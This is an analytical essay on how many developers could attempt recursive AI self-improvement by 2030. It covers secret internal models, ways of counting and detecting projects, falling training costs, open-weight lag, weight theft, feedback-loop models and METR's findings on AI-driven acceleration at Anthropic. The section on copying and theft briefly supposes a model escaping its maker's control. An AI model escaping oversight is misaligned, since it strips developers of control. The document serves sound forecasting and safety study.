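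Both surveys mixed well-funded companies with small academic projects. Baum's list included DeepMind and OpenAI alongside university programmes that model human cognition, such as Soar and ACT-R. Anthropic and xAI, two of the five companies on Field and colleagues' list, did not exist in 2020. So even a thorough list of everyone who claims to be trying may not identify who will be at the frontier five years later. The more important change was that a few companies pulled far ahead of the rest, which a count that weighted all projects equally would have missed.

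### Work behind closed doors

Some relevant work inside known companies never reaches the public. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked researchers whether they expected this to become more common. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and most of the others were academics.

According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 people interviewed expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" by companies or governments. A chart in the paper shows a lower share. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research, half expected the models to stay internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The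 abstract's wording also covers partial restrictions, which may explain part of the gap. Together, the figures suggest that most of those interviewed expected more secrecy, but only about half expected companies to keep such models entirely to themselves.

Twelve participants gave competition as a reason for secrecy, because a model that speeds up AI research would help a rival just as much as its maker. Ten mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't be used for research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. Ten gave the need for revenue as a reason against secrecy. A start-up founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because companies that must raise another $20 billion every year need to show investors growing sales.

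The sample was not random, because Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through personal recommendations and connections made in a training programme for AI safety researchers, which probably attracted people who take the subject seriously. Krueger is also an outspoken critic of RSI research, and told Foom that pursuing it was "unconscionable". The 25 interviews are good evidence of how researchers think about secrecy, though they don't reliably measure how common those views are.

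The expectation has since proved correct at one company. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is not new. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that all three recent models are better than any the public has seen.

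Anyone counting frontier models from public announcements in October 2026 would have missed these three. METR investigated only Anthropic, but if we assume that each of the five companies on Field and colleagues' list withheld three models, the public count would have been 15 too low. That is about as many models as Kumar and Manning expected for a whole year, though the number of actors would still have been right.

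Outsiders would also have found it hard to tell what the models were doing, since they seldom see such work. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published by TIME in October, described the study it covered as a rare look. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much research the leading companies have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas. METR had unusual access, but outsiders still cannot fully check its findings because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind its estimate of how much AI contributed.

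A secret state project would be even harder to count, because a government has no customers or investors to impress and can classify the work. A government could also take over a company's project instead of starting its own, which would change who is in control but not the number of attempts. Several participants in the study by Field and colleagues expected governments to step in if a company kept such a system to itself, and one thought the FBI would raid the company.

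### Why public statements are unreliable

Start-ups have a reason to exaggerate because "recursive" has become a selling point, and *Beyond Superintelligence* aims to separate genuine recursion from marketing. Large companies also depend on investors, and sceptics among the participants in Field and colleagues' study thought this gave them an incentive to overstate what their systems can do. Yet a company may advertise its goal and prefer to hide its methods. According to Schlak, the founders of Recursive Superintelligence are guarded about theirs.

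Academics can have the opposite incentive. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that an academic who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at an AI company said academics worried about losing funding. Field wrote in his newsletter, The Attack Surface, that such discussions regularly reach the chief executives of leading companies but are rarer and meet more scepticism elsewhere. A count based on self-description would therefore include too many companies and too few academic groups, even if both did the same research.

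Something similar may affect international comparisons. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and mostly wanted to make money. Alibaba's stated plans, in Wu's speech about self-improving AI, don't fit that description. The speech may exaggerate Alibaba's interest, though, and the professor may understate it. Settling the matter would require knowing how these companies divide their computing power between research and products.

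Before selling shares to the public, a company in the United States files a document called an S-1. Statements in an S-1 are better evidence than an interview or a slogan, because the company can be liable for misleading investors. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic amended its S-1 in autumn 2026 to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. These filings still have a bias, because lawyers tend to list every risk that might later lead to a lawsuit.

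### Projects counted more than once

A list of organisations can also include the same effort more than once. Google, for example, appears as both Google and Google DeepMind. A start-up that relies on a larger company for money or computing power is harder to classify. It is a separate actor only if it could continue when the larger company objected.

Researchers carry methods between projects as well. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on RSI. Clune worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Sakana AI before he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence. Baum found similar links in 2017, when many of the 45 projects he counted shared staff, parent organisations or collaborations.

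The most common link is probably a shared model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, ran on a language model from Anthropic. If 50 start-ups build research loops around the same company's model, they may be 50 actors, since each can decide what to attempt. But their attempts are heavily correlated, because they all depend on that model's abilities and its owner can cut off their access. The owner can't do that if anyone can download the model's weights.

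A list of companies can also be too short, because a large company may have several teams working on different methods, any of which might reach a self-sustaining loop. The formulas in the previous section use the number of separate chances of success, and the number of companies is only a rough estimate of that.

### Estimating the projects that no list contains

Researchers could in principle estimate the number of AI projects the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch another batch and see how many have marks. Researchers already use the same calculation to estimate the size of hidden human populations.

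Suppose that two teams independently compile lists of RSI projects. One finds 30, the other finds 20, and 12 names are on both. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all projects, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. In general,

total = (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ names on both

The two lists contain 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different projects, so about 12 more would be missing from both. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. A standard small-sample correction gives 49 projects in total, with a 95% range from the 38 already known to about 61.

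The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a project's chance of being on the other. Real lists seldom meet this condition because their compilers read the same news. To see how much this matters, suppose there are 100 projects, 20 well known and 80 obscure.

| | Well-known projects | Obscure projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the world | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| On list A | 18 | 12 | 30 |
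| On list B | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Expected on both | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

(If the lists are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 18 × 12 ÷ 20 = 10.8 for the well-known projects and 12 × 8 ÷ 80 = 1.2 for the obscure ones.) The two teams would see the same figures as before and would again estimate a total of 50, half the true number. The estimate will be too high if the lists differ in coverage. For example, if one team reads mainly English and the other mainly Chinese, their lists will overlap very little.

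Secret projects are a worse problem. If there were 40 more projects that neither team could find, the lists would still have 30 and 20 names with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 50 with the same statistical range, but the true number would be 90. With 400 secret projects, it would be 450. Searching more of the same kinds of source wouldn't reveal the error. A third list compiled from newspapers and websites could show whether the first two were independent, but it would miss the same projects. The method needs a list based on something secret projects can't easily avoid.

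### What chips, power and satellite images can reveal

Large training runs need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice a training run might use 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, one chip would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The table is based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

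| Operations in the training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A 450-megawatt site is hard to hide because it needs a major grid connection or its own power station, and its cooling equipment and backup generators show up in satellite images. Epoch AI combines these images with building permits and company announcements to estimate the capacity of the largest AI data centres. A 4.5-megawatt site could look like an ordinary data centre or fit inside a larger one. Newer chips perform more operations for the same power, so the smallest training run that outsiders can detect keeps getting larger.

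Chip sales provide a separate check, because only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Sales records can show that a buyer has acquired tens of thousands of them. This evidence is weaker if the buyer resells the chips, rents them out or obtains them through intermediaries.

Changes in what researchers publish can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on it in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A group of well-known AI researchers who suddenly stopped publishing might attract the same suspicion. Job advertisements can also reveal what a developer is working on. Schlak reported that OpenAI has openly advertised for a specialist to prevent risks from self-improving systems, at a salary of up to $445,000.

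All these methods are better at finding large projects than at showing what they are for. From above, a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Someone watching Anthropic's data centres in the summer of 2026 could have estimated their power use, but couldn't have known that the company was training Models 2, 3 and 4. Physical evidence can therefore put an upper limit on the number of unknown actors working at the largest scale, but it can't rule out small projects or secret attempts inside companies already on every list.

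## How compute and falling costs change who can try

The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets more performance for the same money, including the developer with the most money.

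Their model is

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested in training, f_h turns money into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Pilz and colleagues follow an imaginary "Capability X" through three groups whose budgets stay fixed. At the start nobody can reach it. As efficiency improves, the largest investor gets there first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By that time the largest investor is far beyond it.

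If Capability X is the ability to start a self-sustaining loop, the performance effect determines when the first actor can do it, and the access effect determines how many others can follow and how soon. The argument for a rising hazard depends on both effects.

### What the leaders can attempt

The computing power used in the largest language-model training runs has grown four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though data on closed models are scarce after early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve customers.

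Single sites have grown too. Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of them. xAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. At 3 × 10^21 operations per chip in 90 days, a site of that size could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in that time, about 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

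Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027 if the trend continues.

This growth in computing power may not continue to 2030. OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year while the world's stock has tripled, so it has grown partly by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two companies start with 20% of the stock and keep growing a third faster than the world does, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling their computing power every year would require capital spending to more than double every year. Spending is already straining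 company finances. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

A slowdown would delay the first success if success depends on scale. It would also help followers, because the leaders have widened their advantage by increasing their budgets faster than everyone else.

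### How fast a known capability gets cheaper

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x a year to 60x, partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4x, and a study of prices for open models found about 3x. Epoch AI's figure uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It therefore leaves out most of the methods that have since taught models to reason.

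*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's capability from its results on many tests, then attributes to algorithmic progress the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on how much compute alone is assumed to help, and estimates for three families of models ranged from 1x to 50x a year. For models with the most efficient algorithms of their day, the central estimate was about 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

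The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper measures how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each level, the author fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median reduction was 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each line was about 60x. The author forecast a 20x reduction for the following year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

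Catching up is the right thing to measure when asking who can repeat a leader's success. But the trend lines are often based on a handful of models, and developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, and warns that the evidence is poor. One critic pointed out that an earlier estimate had wrongly assumed equally good software at every company, so the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

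If a capability costs $1 billion to reach today and the cost falls threefold each year, it will cost $1 billion ÷ 3^4, or about $12 million, after four years. If the cost falls tenfold each year, it will cost $100,000. An actor whose budget is 1/G of the leader's has to wait ln(G) ÷ ln(r) years to afford what the leader can afford now, where r is the factor by which the cost falls each year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after two years | Cost after four years | Wait for an actor with 1% of the leader's budget |
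|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | $111 million | $12 million | 4.2 years |
| 10x | $10 million | $100,000 | 2.0 years |
| 20x | $2.5 million | $6,250 | 1.5 years |
| 60x | $278,000 | $77 | 1.1 years |

A billion-dollar training run is unlikely to be repeatable for $77 in 2030. Some of the fastest gains come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a better one, and this works less well as the small model shrinks. In an example cited in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80% on a mathematics test, a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

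The estimates are also in computing operations rather than dollars. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would reduce the $12 million to about $4 million. But prices can rise in the short run, and by May 2026 heavy demand had raised the cost of renting a chip by about 30%.

Very small developers may gain much less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with the older designs they replaced, and finds that the advantage grows with scale. According to Epoch AI's summary, the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that. If the pattern holds, it matters most for hobbyists and less for companies such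 as Moonshot, in China, which trained its Kimi K2.5 model with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is a large run, though little more than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

### What an attempt costs besides the training run

The price falls only for capabilities that somebody has already reached. Nobody has reached a self-sustaining loop, so nobody knows what one would cost. In 2030, a group that can cheaply reproduce the best model of 2026 may still be four years behind the leading developers.

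The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can copy much from others. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and both companies spend billions on data, including the simulated tasks that models practise on.

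A loop also needs computing power to run its AI researchers. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it averaged the equivalent of roughly a million H100s, so each chip cost about $16,000 for the year. If 1,000 AI researchers needed ten chips each around the clock, running them would cost $160 million a year, 13 times the cost of the $12 million training run. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper, but a group in the middle of an attempt would probably spend the savings on more researchers or better ones.

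In an invented example, an attempt costs $5 billion, including $1 billion for the final training run. If only that run becomes 81 times cheaper, the attempt still costs about $4 billion. This estimate is too high for an actor repeating a known success, who can skip many of the experiments, but it may be about right for an actor trying something new. Falling training costs are therefore better evidence that many groups will soon have strong models than that many will attempt RSI.

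### How far open-weight models lag

Many actors don't need to train a model, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download and run those models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its earlier figure was three months and 7 points, so the gap has not narrowed.

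The lag in hacking ability, which matters more for misuse, looks longer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October 2026, a comparison in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be closer to eight months. Part of the difference may arise because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that sometimes set them up badly.

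Even an eight-month lag is short, and the open models are useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

The lag usually measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that is different from how long the followers will take to reach where the leaders are today. The two could diverge quickly if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a follower is four months behind, and the leader then doubles its pace while the follower does not. A year later, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and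 the follower 12, so the follower is 16 months of work behind. A short lag in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that followers could keep up with a leader whose AI was already speeding up its research.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. In May 2026 Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important tests, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. The release is a reason not to count on a lag close to 12 months, though it doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because general tests don't measure the most dangerous abilities.

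### Copying and theft

A developer that keeps its weights private can still have them stolen. Pilz and colleagues list theft by competitors, states and large terrorist groups among the ways a capability can spread. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief would avoid the whole cost of training and immediately have the same model as its developer.

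In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, judge that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the weights. A recipe is easier to memorize than weights, but the thief would still need the chips and perhaps three months to train the model.

Distillation, or training one model on another's output, lets a developer partly copy a model without breaking in to steal it. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to imitate it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models. According to an Epoch AI article, about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion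 from Claude. Its author guesses that distillation cuts a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it. A company can prevent this kind of copying by keeping its best model for its own use, but that doesn't stop someone from stealing the weights.

Each of these routes lets one developer's success create more actors, but the risks they pose are not independent. A thief who runs a stolen model gets its flaws as well as its abilities, so if the original would eventually have escaped its maker's control, the copy probably would too. The thief also needs enough chips to run many copies of the model as AI researchers, which limits the danger mainly to states and large companies.

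### Whether latecomers would matter

The main objection to worrying about the growing number of developers is that computing power is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI concludes that copying and clever methods probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Leading developers can also copy their competitors' ideas, and running more of the best AI models may speed up their own research.

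The first self-sustaining loop would therefore probably start at one of a few leading companies. A group that could afford to repeat it three years later would matter only if the first loop had left the world largely unchanged.

The 71% figure overstates the concentration of computing power, because owners rent out much of what they own. The five leading AI companies probably used less than half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total in operation is equivalent to about 16 million H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or 0.2% of the total. At $16,000 per chip per year, that would cost about $130 million, which many companies and most governments could pay. The leaders' advantage is that they can do far more computation than this at once.

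Latecomers would also matter a great deal if the first loop slowed down short of superintelligence and neither caused a catastrophe nor prevented anyone from trying again. Everyone else would then know that it could be done. In the earlier example, where all attempts faced a 50% chance that no current method could work, that knowledge would double every other actor's chance of success from 1% to 2% a year. Rivals would also learn which methods were worth trying. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, some of them with several times less computing power.

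The number of these repeat attempts before the end of 2030 depends on when the first success comes. Suppose, with invented figures, that five actors can afford a $1 billion attempt, and that ten times as many can afford one each time the price falls tenfold. If the first success came today and the price fell threefold a year, about 400 actors could afford to repeat it by the end of 2030. If it came at the end of 2028, 45 could, or 500 if the price fell tenfold a year. If it came in the middle of 2030, cheaper training would add few new actors by the end of the year at either rate, and most of the extra risk would come from stolen or published weights.

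## Whether AI research can speed itself up

A self-sustaining loop can exist only if AI raises the productivity of research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. An equation closely related to the economic model in Davidson's report captures both effects:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic quality, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and R is the research input, the combined work of people and AI. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. Doubling the research input makes progress twice as fast if λ = 1, but only 41% faster if λ = 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by 29% unless the research input grows.

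With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of these diminishing returns in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

AI could supply that growing effort. In the simplest case, R grows in proportion to A, for instance because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips do twice as much AI research. Replacing R with A in the equation gives

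growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes one year. Ten doublings make the algorithms about 1,000 times better.

| λ − β | Time for the second doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 years | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 1.23 years | 30 years |

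AI does the research in all three rows, so full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In the top row, an infinite number of doublings would take 5.3 years, so something outside the equation has to stop the process before then. The exponents can also change, so a loop might accelerate for two years and then fade because the easy improvements have run out.

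### When experiments hold the loop back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose research combines AI labour and experiments in equal parts, and AI labour multiplies while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. The effect on total research input depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

| Increase in AI labour | Fully replaces experiments | Partly replaces experiments | Mostly can't replace them |
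|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 50.5 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |

(The columns show the average of labour and computing power, the square root of their product, and their harmonic mean.)

In the middle column, research input grows only with the square root of AI labour, so the condition for acceleration becomes λ/2 > β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, the loop would accelerate if computing power were no constraint, but in this column it fades. In the last column, even unlimited AI labour can't quite double the research input, so the loop can go only as fast as developers can add chips.

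Nobody outside the companies knows which column is closest to the truth. A new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it can take thousands of chips for weeks, however quickly an AI wrote the code. But a better researcher needs fewer experiments, and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality. That saving helps less if developers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest current models, since that scale keeps growing.

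Cunningham and colleagues list several other possible bottlenecks. People might still have to judge which research questions are worth asking. Developers might also run short of good data or of chips, which they need both to run the AI researchers and to train new models. More revenue from better AI could ease some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data, in which case data is an unlikely bottleneck.

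### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his eight co-authors compare how much AI speeds up AI research with how much it would need to for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers have reported, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents first came out.

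Because the gains compound, the difference is larger than it looks. Over ten points, 15% per point would make research four times as productive, while 9% makes it 2.4 times as productive. On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, that corresponds to each improvement leading to 0.6 more, which gives 2.5 improvements in total, including the first, before the chain stops.

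The paper describes the 9% as a rough estimate. It relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. But the paper also finds ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and its model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If research productivity really doubled while the index rose by less than five points, the loop would be above the threshold, because at the threshold rate of 15% per point, doubling takes about five points (1.15^5 ≈ 2).

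Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related condition by treating improvements like infections. His "reproduction number" is

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

where a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. To take invented values, suppose a one-unit gain could raise productivity by 20%, half of this survives, and research gets 8% harder. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 20 ÷ 8 = 1.25, and small gains grow from one generation of models to the next. If only a third survived, the number would be 0.83 and they would shrink.

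The time it takes to develop a new model limits how fast this growth can be. If each generation multiplies a small gain by 1.25 and there are two generations a year, the gain can grow by at most 56% in a year (1.25² ≈ 1.56), even if each step of the research is nearly instantaneous. Shorter development cycles would raise that limit.

In Burtsev's model, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly while its research loop is too weak to sustain itself. A loop that has just become strong enough may also look like ordinary progress for a while. So rapid gains on benchmarks can't show whether a loop sustains itself, and Burtsev notes that existing tests don't measure how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. He presents his scenarios as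 demonstrations, not forecasts.

A loop that starts above the threshold may also drop below it later. In Burtsev's reference scenario, research is twice as hard halfway to the limit of current methods and five times as hard 80% of the way there. If AI's contribution stayed constant, a loop with a reproduction number of 1.5 would fall below 1 after a third of the way there. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and restart the process.

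In his model, the number of developers also matters in a way that the formula for independent attempts leaves out. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither can sustain a loop alone, and each also gains 0.4 from every unit of improvement the other makes. A gain of one unit at both companies then leads to a further 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units at each, which puts the two together above the threshold. More developers can therefore raise the chance of a self-sustaining loop by sharing methods, even if none could sustain one alone. Growing secrecy would weaken this effect. Researchers moving between companies would strengthen it, as would start-ups all building on the same model.

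### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has the best outside evidence on how much AI research is speeding up at a leading company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

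The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as in the two years before it.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a program or a language model can grade the answers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its own team disagreed about how to read the evidence. Most of the people who worked on the assessment had expected diminishing returns to make any large acceleration difficult, but they came to think that a doubling was likely.

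METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress 1.2 times as fast as before without that extra help. The extra help then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). This figure excludes the help AI already gave before October 2025.

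People still run AI research. METR reported that AI on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, and found no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is evidence against a strict bottleneck at Anthropic's current level of automation, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI labour grew a hundredfold while the supply of chips grew severalfold.

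### Why productive staff do not make progress equally fast

A company whose staff are twice as productive will usually not improve its models twice as fast. Better-equipped researchers still wait for experiments, and some of their extra work duplicates what others have done. If AI multiplies the output of staff by m, the effect on algorithmic progress is roughly

increase in the pace of algorithmic progress = m^(wλ)

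where w is the weight of labour, as opposed to experiments, in the research input. With w = 0.5 and λ = 1, staff have to become four times as productive to double the pace.

Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power. If half of Anthropic's past progress came from added computing power, and that half has continued at the same rate, the other half has to go three times as fast to double the total pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). The table shows how productive staff would have to be.

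| wλ | Staff productivity needed to double algorithmic progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

The claim that AI doubles overall progress is therefore much stronger than the claim that it doubles staff productivity. The effect of a one-time productivity gain also fades. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, doubling the research input doubles the pace of progress at first, but the pace returns to its original level once the algorithms are four times better. To sustain the faster pace, AI has to keep making researchers more productive.

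Staff at Anthropic report gains that would be large enough. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If wλ is 0.3, a twelvefold gain would make algorithmic progress 2.1 times as fast, so the polls could be right without contradicting METR's much lower figure for progress. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and an individual's gain is different from a company's.

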